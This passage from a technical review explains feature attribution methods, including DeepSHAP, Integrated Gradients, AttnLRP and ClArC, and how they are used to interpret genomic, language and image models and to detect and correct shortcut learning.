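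*The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* used DeepSHAP to explain a model's predictions for individual stretches of regulatory DNA. The references for each sequence were 100 shuffled copies that preserved how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurred. The study then used TF-MoDISco to find the motifs behind each pattern of regulatory activity.

Researchers can also use clustering to compare two networks. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* (2026) pooled DeepLIFT fragments from a new model of immune cells and its predecessor. Fragments from the new model were significantly overrepresented in 23 clusters. The study used 1,082 sequences that the new model predicted better, so the clusters help explain those improvements but don't show how often the two models differ on other sequences.

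Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, trained BPNet on protein binding and ChromBPNet on accessibility, using the same regions of the mouse stem-cell genome. They applied DeepSHAP and TF-MoDISco to both models and found the Nanog motif only in the binding model. A list of motifs therefore describes what a network uses to predict a particular output, and a motif missing from the list may still matter for another output.

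They then measured each motif's effect on predicted accessibility in two ways. They inserted it into 256 shuffled backgrounds to measure its effect in isolation, and replaced it with random letters in its natural sequence to measure its effect in context. The effect in context was about 35% larger than in isolation for strong versions of the combined Oct4–Sox2 motif, and about 300% larger for weak versions, mostly because neighbouring motifs reinforced the weak ones. Using only shuffled backgrounds would therefore have badly underestimated the effect of weak motifs.

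CRISPR experiments supported the importance of context. Weilert and colleagues chose a stretch of DNA with two identical Sox2 motifs, one close to several other motifs and one further away. Disrupting the closer one reduced accessibility more than threefold, while disrupting the other reduced it only slightly. The effect sizes differed somewhat from the model's predictions, but the model correctly predicted which motif mattered more.

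## Attribution in language models, for one prompt and for many

Text, like DNA, is a string of symbols, but a language model uses tens of thousands of different symbols instead of four. These symbols, called tokens, are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding, and calculates with those numbers from then on. Marian-MT, a small translation model, has about 50,000 tokens and 512 numbers in each embedding.

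Attribution methods work on token embeddings, and most points in embedding space don't correspond to any token. Suppose the embedding of "Paris" is (4, 0) and that of "Rome" is (0, 2). The point halfway between them, (2, 1), doesn't correspond to a word. IG's path from the reference to the input is therefore mostly off-distribution. DeepLIFT doesn't use a path, but its reference may still not correspond to any text.

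### What to compare a prompt with

| Reference | Question | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding at every position | Why this output and not the output for zeros? | No token has this embedding, so the output for it may be arbitrary |
| Padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length | Why this output and not the output for a blank text? | Models normally skip padding, so its embedding may have had little training |
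| Mask token, which hides a word | Why this output and not the output with the words hidden? | A text made only of masks is unlike the training data, and many text generators have no mask token |
| Matched prompt that differs in one fact | Why this answer and not the answer to the other prompt? | Everything the prompts share scores zero |

The zero embedding is a common choice of reference. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of a reference that represents the absence of information. But a transformer, the design behind most current language models, also adds information about each token's position (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025, *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*). If the user sets only the token embeddings to zero, the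 reference still contains the positions.

A matched prompt is ordinary text, so the model's output for it is meaningful. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, or their positions won't line up.

### Which token, which score

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. An attribution therefore explains one output token. If the model answers "The capital is Paris", the scores for "The" reveal little about the choice of city, so a user interested in that choice would explain "Paris". Explaining a whole translation takes a table of scores, with a row for each source token and a column for each output token.

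The user must also choose a score for that token. With matched prompts, the difference between the logits of the two possible answers works well because anything that raises both equally cancels out.

IG and DeepLIFT return a score for each dimension of a token's embedding, but users usually want one score per token. Summing the scores preserves the sign and completeness. Many studies instead take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If a token's two dimensions contribute 3 and −3, the sum is 0 and the norm is about 4.2. The norm shows that the token was involved, but not whether it raised or lowered the output, and the token scores no longer add up to the change in output.

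### Attention and normalisation

Attention is one of two operations in transformers that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the original LRP rules don't cover. It lets each position collect information from others. An attention head multiplies a vector from the current position, the query, by a vector from every position, the key. A softmax turns the results into weights, and the head uses them to take a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values.

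The weights and the values both depend on the input, so the head multiplies changing numbers by each other. Scores based on ordinary gradients then add up to twice the output, as they do with the gates of an LSTM. For the product 2 × 3, each factor gets a score of 6, for a total of 12.

The second operation is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The inputs 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become −1 and 1. The inputs 2 and 6 also become −1 and 1. Since multiplying the inputs by a constant doesn't change the result, gradient times input always adds up to zero across this layer.

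Normalisation also causes a problem for IG with a zero reference. Shrinking all the embeddings by the same factor hardly changes their normalised values until the embeddings are almost zero. Much of the change in the output can therefore happen in a tiny stretch at the start of the path, which evenly spaced steps may miss.

Researchers adapted LRP to transformers in stages. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) passed relevance back only as far as the attention heads, to score each head. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of a fuller version from 2022 used LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately.

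AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, covers both kinds of block in one backward pass. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, write it as gradient times input with these changes:

- **Products.** Each factor gets half its usual score, so 2 × 3 gives 3 and 3. The rule applies to queries times keys and again to weights times values.
- **Softmax.** The ordinary gradient stays.
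- **Normalisation.** The backward pass treats the standard deviation as a constant. In the example with inputs 1 and 3, the second output is then (x₂ − x₁)/2, and the inputs score −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 1.
- **Activation functions.** The slope is f(z)/z, as in ordinary LRP.

### From words to internal parts

If two matched prompts differ in one token, completeness alone determines the input scores, because that token must receive the whole change in output. Matched prompts are more informative about the model's internals, where the changed token affects many attention heads and neurons.

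Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and explain the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose this difference is 5 for France and −4 for Italy, so there is a change of 9 to explain. Suppose also that everything that differs between the prompts passes through four parts of one layer. The software moves the input embeddings in steps from the Italy prompt to the France prompt and records each part's activation and gradient on the way. With invented numbers:

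| Part | Activation, France | Activation, Italy | Average gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| Head B | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron C | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neuron D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The scores add up to 9. Head A contributes most, and head B works against "Paris". Neuron C scores zero because it is equally active on both prompts, but it might still be essential, for instance if it detects that the question is about capitals. Comparing the France prompt with "The currency of France is" could reveal that.

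Multiplying the total change in activation by the average gradient is exact only in special cases, such as when the activation changes in equal steps. A method called conductance avoids this restriction by multiplying the change at each step by the gradient there:

conductance = Σₖ (hₖ − hₖ₋₁) × ∂F/∂h at step k

If a part's activation rises from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1, with gradients of 2 and 1 at the two steps, its conductance is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The simpler formula gives 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, but Arora and colleagues found that the two formulas agreed closely in language models.

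Scores from different layers shouldn't be added together, because an early head may affect the output through a later one, and both scores then include the same change.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers attribute to learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied IG, conductance and four other methods to the last layer of a language model that recognises Alzheimer's disease from patient data, and to an autoencoder's features for that layer. They then traced the feature scores back to the input tokens with the chain rule. For gradient times activation, their measure of instability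 was about 5.6 with or without the autoencoder, although they had expected its features to make attributions more stable. Instability fell to between 1.0 and 1.6 only after they trained another network to produce stable explanations.

### Finding the parts that serve a task

To find which parts of a model matter for a task, researchers average each part's scores over many pairs of matched prompts. Positive and negative scores can cancel out in the average, so *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies AttnLRP-style rules to forecasting models, averages absolute values instead.

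Arora and colleagues compared such rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of model and task. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which person a sentence refers to. The largest of the four models, Llama 3.1, has 8 billion parameters.

The benchmark's main measure, CPR, tests a ranking by keeping the top parts as they are and giving all the others their activations from the matched prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the original change in the logit difference that the kept parts recover. In the capital example, the logit difference rises from −4 to 5, a change of 9. If the layers above are linear, keeping only head A gives −4 + 8 = 4, so the faithfulness is 8/9, or 0.89. Keeping A and D gives 6 and a faithfulness of 10/9, or 1.11. This is above 1 because head B, which opposed "Paris", is not kept. CPR is the area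 under the faithfulness curve as the share of kept parts rises from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking gets about 0.25.

Half of that area comes from keeping more than half of the parts, so CPR gives little weight to small sets. Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, compactness. It averages the share of prompts on which the original answer still beats the alternative, using a logarithmic scale for the fraction of parts kept. On this scale, going from 0.1% to 1% of the parts counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

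They also introduced their own method, Matryoshka. It gives every part a score and draws a random number k at each training step. It mostly keeps the k highest-scoring parts, moves the others towards their activations on the matched prompt, and adjusts the scores to favour the original answer. Two older methods also learn which parts to keep, but for one target size at a time. The expected gradients here use matched prompts as references. These are the averages on the validation data, with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the parts:

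| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| IG, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Learned mask, Node Pruning | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Learned mask, DBM | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka | 2.06 | 0.48 |

IG, expected gradients and AttnLRP had almost the same CPR, provided IG used ten steps. Using 30 steps didn't improve IG's score. A method related to AttnLRP that treats the attention weights as constants scored only 0.72, so a token's effect on those weights matters.

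Matryoshka is closely related to IG. Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, its first step of plain gradient descent gives IG scores minus their mean, with the middle of the path weighted most heavily. When they kept the scores fixed during training, CPR was 1.33, about the same as for IG. The rest of the gain came from learning the scores. On the test data, Matryoshka had a higher CPR than IG, expected gradients and AttnLRP in all 12 combinations.

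But its advantage in compactness was tiny, and it was behind for connections between parts. There, expected gradients had a CPR of 1.59 to Matryoshka's 6.59, and a compactness of 0.94 to Matryoshka's 0.83. A CPR of 6.59 means the reduced models moved the logit difference, on average, more than six times as far as the full model did. Matryoshka is very good at finding connections that favour the answer and leaving out those that oppose it. But the opposing connections also matter for understanding how the model normally reaches its answer, and for that purpose a faithfulness near 1 would be a better target. The benchmark's public leaderboard, where Matryoshka scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95, also uses CPR.

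### Do the scores help a second model translate?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested attributions by giving them to another model. They used eight methods to compute tables of scores from trained translation models, then fed the tables into the attention layers of an untrained student. The student learned to translate by training on 220,000 sentence pairs. They combined the embedding dimensions with the L2 norm, which helped the student more than averaging did.

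They measured success with BLEU, which compares short word sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The student received scores computed from the correct translation even during testing, so these numbers don't measure ordinary translation quality. The table shows German to English, with the student's own attention multiplied by the scores from Marian-MT:

| Scores given to the student | Human translation, encoder | Marian-MT's own translation, encoder | Human translation, cross-attention |
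|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 | 25.8 |
| IG | 35.4 | 67.3 | 28.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 66.3 | 26.3 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 75.4 | 25.6 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 24.7 |

The encoder reads the source sentence, and cross-attention connects it to the translation. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the model's internal activations change. Random attribution scores lowered the first result to 23.0, so the student benefited from real attributions.

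IG and DeepLIFT had similar scores for German and Arabic. But when the student had to reproduce Marian-MT's French-to-English translations, IG scored 75.8 and DeepLIFT 62.9.

Attention weights did much better than either method in the encoder, but this is weak evidence that they explain the model better. The student receives the scores inside its attention layers, which favours scores that resemble attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found support for this when they trained another transformer to predict the scores. The better it predicted a method's top three source tokens for each output token, the more that method helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. In cross-attention, IG did better than attention weights for both German and French. Attention weights also leave out the value vectors, so a token with a large weight contributes nothing if its value vector is zero.

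### What an average over prompts describes

With an image classifier, researchers can often average attributions over the training images. A language model's training text is vast, and outsiders can rarely see most of it, so they average over prompts they have written or collected. The mix of prompts then affects how the heads rank. Suppose one head contributes 2 on questions about famous capitals and nothing on obscure ones, while a second head does the reverse. With 90 famous capitals and 10 obscure ones, their averages are 1.8 and 0.2. With 50 of each, both averages are 1. Neither mix is correct, because neither is a sample of the text the model was trained on or will process in use.

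A high average therefore shows that a part helps to separate the two answers on prompts like these, but the model may still need a part with a low average, as neuron C illustrates. Averages also can't show which training texts the model learned its capitals from.

Testing a ranking on other tasks can extend the conclusion a little. Arora and colleagues ranked the parts of Llama 3.1 on one task and tested the ranking on another. Rankings transferred well between some tasks, and the same two attention heads ranked high for subtraction, addition and calculations with months. This suggests that the heads do something common to all three. But the prompts were short and built from templates, so the model may rely on other parts when the same calculation appears in a long word problem.

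## Testing a conclusion drawn from many explanations

Averages, clusters and lists of motifs all describe patterns that recur in a model's attributions. A recurring pattern is still only a hypothesis about the model. Suppose the fruit packer finds that blue backgrounds score highly in most photographs that the network labels "bruised". Three further claims are now open to test:

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
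|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the background | Change the background in held-out photographs | Turning grey into blue makes "bruised" more likely, and turning it green doesn't |
| The dependence causes mistakes | Compare apples on the usual and unusual backgrounds | The network does much worse on the unusual ones |
| The network learned this from the packer's photographs | Retrain with the association removed | The dependence disappears, but remains in networks retrained on the original photographs |

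### Editing, comparing and retraining

The edits should use photographs that played no part in finding the pattern, because anyone who looks through enough clusters will find a pattern by chance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compute a score from such edits in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the suspected feature to images that lack it and that the model assigns to other classes. The score is the fraction of these images that switch to the class associated with the feature, so if 180 of 200 switch, the score is 0.9.

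Adding a feature and removing it can have different effects on a prediction. A blue background might be enough on its own to make the network predict "bruised", yet removing it from a photograph of a badly bruised apple might change nothing, because the bruise is also enough. Removal is often harder, too. Anders and colleagues point out that an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, so whoever removes it has to guess what was there.

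Edited photographs may look unnatural, so it helps to compare groups of unedited ones too. Suppose the packer's 1,000 test photographs divide like this:

| Group | Photographs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bruised, blue tray | 450 | 99% |
| Bruised, grey belt | 50 | 30% |
| Sound, grey belt | 450 | 99% |
| Sound, blue tray | 50 | 40% |

The overall accuracy is 92.6%, but the average of the four groups is only 67%. The bruises on the grey belt might be fainter, which would confound this comparison. The edit rules that out by changing only the background.

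To test the third claim, the packer can leave out the photographs with blue trays, or balance them so that blue is equally common for both kinds of apple. Balancing trains the network to ignore blue, so it can also remove a sensitivity acquired in pre-training. If the packer instead leaves out every blue photograph and the network still responds to blue, the sensitivity came from something other than the packer's photographs, as with the yellow circles that affected fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models. Either way, the packer should train several networks on each version of the data, because two networks can differ by chance.

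Varying the strength of the association gives even better evidence. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a coloured square in the corner of some CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and trained a small network to distinguish dogs, ships and cars. They trained a new network for each of 17 shares of marked dog photographs, from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks labelled more of the ships with the square as dogs. Accuracy on dogs without the square stayed high until nearly all the training dogs had one. Because each network was trained from scratch, it must have learned to rely on the square from the marked photographs.

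### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

All these tests require someone to name the feature first. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people could use explanations to identify it. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age categories, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. To create a shortcut, they gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network a shortcut model if its score on the edit test was above 0.85, and a clean model if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

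They tested four attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), guided backpropagation, and IG with a black reference. They compared maps using structural similarity (SSIM), and read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The "ideal map" in the table highlights only the tag. These are the results for IG:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
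|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Clean model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Shortcut and clean models, both on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut and clean models, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

IG highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog photographs, the results for the two models were almost the same, 0.79 and 0.77. With the plain gradient, the clean model's maps were closer to the ideal than the shortcut model's, at 0.76 against 0.71. Someone who saw only these maps could easily have concluded that the clean model relied on the tag.

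The last row of the table represents an analyst who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the analyst to the problem. The similarity of 0.35 doesn't establish this on its own, because it means the two models' maps looked rather different. But networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can also have quite different maps, so the difference needn't come from a shortcut. To interpret the row, we would need to know how similar the maps of two clean models are.

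A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, gives more direct evidence. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
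|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has named, such as a hospital tag. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a 3, while people who saw no explanation gave it a 4. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected it. The study did not include IG.

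*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on the same task, and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

### Shortcuts that the maps can't show

An attribution method can't highlight a shortcut that appears in none of the images analysed. Bacha and George demonstrated this by fine-tuning a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square added to the training photographs of sheep but not to the test photographs. The network then mistook many of the test sheep for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, which doesn't show that the network was missing a red square.

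They found the cause by tracing the error back to the training images. For the test image and each training image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, then took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

S = cos(∇L(test image), ∇L(training image))

S is positive if a small training step on that training image would also reduce the loss on the test image, and negative if it would increase that loss. The training images with the most influence were sheep with the red square. Bacha and George then computed the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of a training image. The resulting map of the parts that matter for the test prediction highlighted the square.

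The sheep are only one example, but Bacha and George also tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. For each pair, they kept only the highest-scoring 20% of the training image's pixels, trained the network on the resulting image for one step, and measured the change in loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. This supports using the maps to predict how one more training step would affect the finished network. The experiment doesn't reconstruct the training that had already happened, so retraining without the square is still the direct test. Tracing also requires access to the training images, which an outside auditor may not have.

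A reference-based method can also reveal a shortcut that is missing from the input, because a feature can receive a nonzero score when it is present only in the reference. Suppose the sheep logit is 2 × (sheep) + 3 × (square), and the photograph shows a sheep without the square, so the input is (1, 0). Against the reference (0, 0), the scores are 2 and 0. Against (0, 1), an image with the square but no sheep, they are 2 and −3, so the absence of the square lowered the sheep logit relative to that reference. An analyst could get such scores by drawing references from the training data, provided that some of them contain the square.

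Sometimes the map of an unmarked image does contain a clue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that relied on a marker in a fixed place. On images without the marker, the Grad-CAM map still peaked there 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. One bright spot in an empty corner might look like noise, but the same spot in hundreds of maps would look suspicious. This works only if the marker stays in one place.

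A shortcut can also go unnoticed because people can't recognise it, even when the map covers it. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on hand X-rays, IG's similarity to the ideal map was 0.67 for the tag but only 0.19 for the blurred background. Achara and colleagues' OSCAR method doesn't need a visible cue, but it can search only for an attribute that someone has named.

Dividing images into meaningful segments can help find visible shortcuts that are rare or change position. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the scores within each segment and collects the results in a table. It reports finding shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of images. The approach depends on the software separating the shortcut into its own segment. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of another method, it isolated the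 hospital tag in only 25% of their examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Removing a suspected feature from the network

Some features are hard to edit in an image, such as the heads of the mannequins that wear stoles in ImageNet. Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC, which Anders and colleagues proposed, edits the network's internal activations instead. Its projective version works like this:

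1. Take images of one class and sort them by whether they contain the suspected feature.
2. Record their activations at one layer and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the feature's direction, v.
3. Let z be the average activation of the images without the feature. Replace every activation a that passes through the layer with

a′ = a + (v·z − v·a) v

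Every image now has the same value along v, so the later layers can't use differences in that direction. The network needs no further training.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), z = (2, 1) and a = (2, 4). Then v·a is 4.4 and v·z is 2, so the correction subtracts 2.4v from a and leaves (0.56, 2.08). If the first number also carried evidence about the object, the correction has weakened that evidence by reducing the number from 2 to 0.56. The method removes the suspected feature alone if the feature's direction is at right angles to everything else the network uses.

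The augmentative version adds the feature to images of other classes and continues training, so that the feature no longer predicts one class. Anders and colleagues tried it on their networks for coloured digits, some of which were right only about 10% of the time when every test digit had the colour. After the correction, all the networks were nearly as accurate on these coloured digits as on the ordinary test digits, where accuracy was about 99%. On ImageNet, adding the jigsaw pattern to every test image had made accuracy collapse, and the correction raised it to about 50%.

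Correcting a network also tests the original hypothesis. If the network relies on a feature, removing it should improve accuracy on images where the feature suggests the wrong answer and may reduce accuracy where it suggests the right one. Accuracy on images without the feature should hardly change. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because the shortcut raises the score on a test set where the feature and the class are associated as usual. Removing a random direction is a useful control. With the coloured digits, removing a random direction made the network much worse, while removing the colour's direction improved accuracy on coloured digits.

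Anders and colleagues also studied a network that classifies skin lesions. In its data, colourful plasters appeared only beside one kind of benign mole. They found a direction for the plasters and added it to every image's activations at one layer. The average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, while that of the benign mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94, so the network was clearly sensitive to this direction. Projective ClArC almost restored the original probabilities. This is weak evidence that it works on real plasters because, as the researchers acknowledge, it removed the same direction they had just added. For real plasters, they relied on attribution maps, in which the plasters became less important and the moles more important.

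In their last example, a network that classified faces as male or female was using shirt collars as evidence for "male". The images that defined the direction for collars all showed men, many with visible ears, so the direction also partly captured men and ears. A correction meant to reduce the importance of collars did so on men but not reliably on women, the people the shortcut harmed. The correction reversed a larger share of the network's errors than of its correct answers, but overall accuracy fell because 94% of the network's answers had been correct.

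### Correcting a model with groups found by clustering

ClArC requires labels showing which images contain the suspected feature, and people rarely have them. Clustering the attribution maps with SpRAy could provide these labels. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tested how good the resulting labels are and whether they are good enough for correcting a model.

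The experiments used five datasets, four of them in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the shortcut feature and 98% of the other class lacked it. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the feature, but only 2% of the other did. Each rare group therefore had 10 images, 8 for training and 2 for validation. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural imbalance, which was milder.

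The uncorrected networks scored well on ordinary validation data. In the symmetric version of Squares, where the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, the network scored 97.5% on that data but only 51.1% on balanced test data, because it relied on the background instead of the square.

SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions of a hair-colour task in which gender was the shortcut. The table shows the accuracy of SpRAy's labels in the group where it was lowest, and the average accuracy over the four groups before and after correction. Right-Reason ClArC is a variant that retrains the network with a penalty for responding to the feature's direction.

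| Dataset and shortcut | Worst label accuracy | Before | Projective ClArC: true labels, SpRAy labels | Right-Reason ClArC: true labels, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric: background brightness | 81.8% | 51.1% | 78.6%, 76.1% | 79.6%, 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric: background brightness | 98.4% | 68.1% | 85.2%, 76.2% | 92.4%, 90.4% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric: watermark opacity | 20.0% | 51.3% | 65.9%, 64.6% | 68.7%, 57.0% |
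| Breast cancer tissue, asymmetric: hospital's colour tint | 64.5% | 75.4% | 81.5%, 76.5% | 75.1%, 75.8% |
| Follicles: size | 63.4% | 72.5% | 76.6%, 78.3% | 79.8%, 68.8% |

For the smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. Delzer and Bender also tested two correction methods that don't use explanations. Across the four methods and five datasets, SpRAy's labels gave worse results than the true labels in 14 of 20 cases.

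Too few validation images can also make a correction less effective. In the asymmetric Squares data, the labels were almost perfect, yet the result of projective ClArC fell from 85.2% to 76.2%. With two validation images in a rare group, a network's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing the best settings is largely luck. The same problem affects anyone who compares groups to test for a shortcut. In the tissue data, Right-Reason ClArC didn't improve the network even with true labels, although three other methods did, so a failed correction doesn't rule out the suspected feature as a shortcut.

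Knowing about the shortcut in advance also made the clustering easier. Delzer and Bender tried many settings, and almost always had to draw the groups by hand on a plot because automatic clustering gave unusable labels. They doubt that someone who didn't know about the shortcut could have found the same groups.

In two cases, SpRAy grouped the images by a feature other than the planted shortcut, so Delzer and Bender count them as failures. It separated tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and hair images by the colour of the background. The bar appeared in only one class, though, so the network may have been using it. Editing the bar would have settled the question, but Delzer and Bender left that test for other work.

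Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent method, and it didn't need group labels. It generates slightly altered images that change the network's prediction, and an expert then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. It gave the best average group accuracy in six of the nine versions. The expert in the experiment was another network, trained on balanced data, but in practice a person would have to judge the images.

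### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging many explanations reduces random errors but not an error that they all share. Suppose a model ignores a watermark, but the attribution method tends to give it 0.3 because it stands out from the background. Suppose also that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects each score, independently of the others:

| Images averaged | Expected score | Standard error |
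|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The true contribution is zero for every image. A single score is too noisy to trust, but averaging over 10,000 images makes the wrong answer look certain. Clustering has the same weakness, since maps that share an error can form a neat group.

There is good evidence for shared errors of this kind. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of clean models highlighted the hospital tag, and Clark and colleagues found the same with watermarks. Clark and colleagues therefore object to a common reading of the horse classifier. A map highlighted the source tag, which was specific to horse photographs, but this doesn't establish that such maps reveal what a model has learned. Editing the tag provides stronger evidence about that classifier.

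One remedy is to compute the same average for a control model, trained on data in which the watermark is equally common in every class. If both models average 0.3, the score is not evidence of a shortcut. If the audited model averages 0.8 and the control averages 0.3, something other than the error they share must explain the difference of 0.5. Subtracting the control's average works only if the error is about the same size in both models. Several control models are better than one because their maps will differ.

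The limits proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* still apply when an analyst adds more explanations. Editing inputs and averaging the effects avoids errors in the attribution method, because each effect is a measured change in the model's output. Global importance analysis does this for DNA motifs. However, the edits can share an error. If every pasted watermark has a sharp edge that real watermarks lack, the average includes the effect of that edge, however many images the analyst uses.
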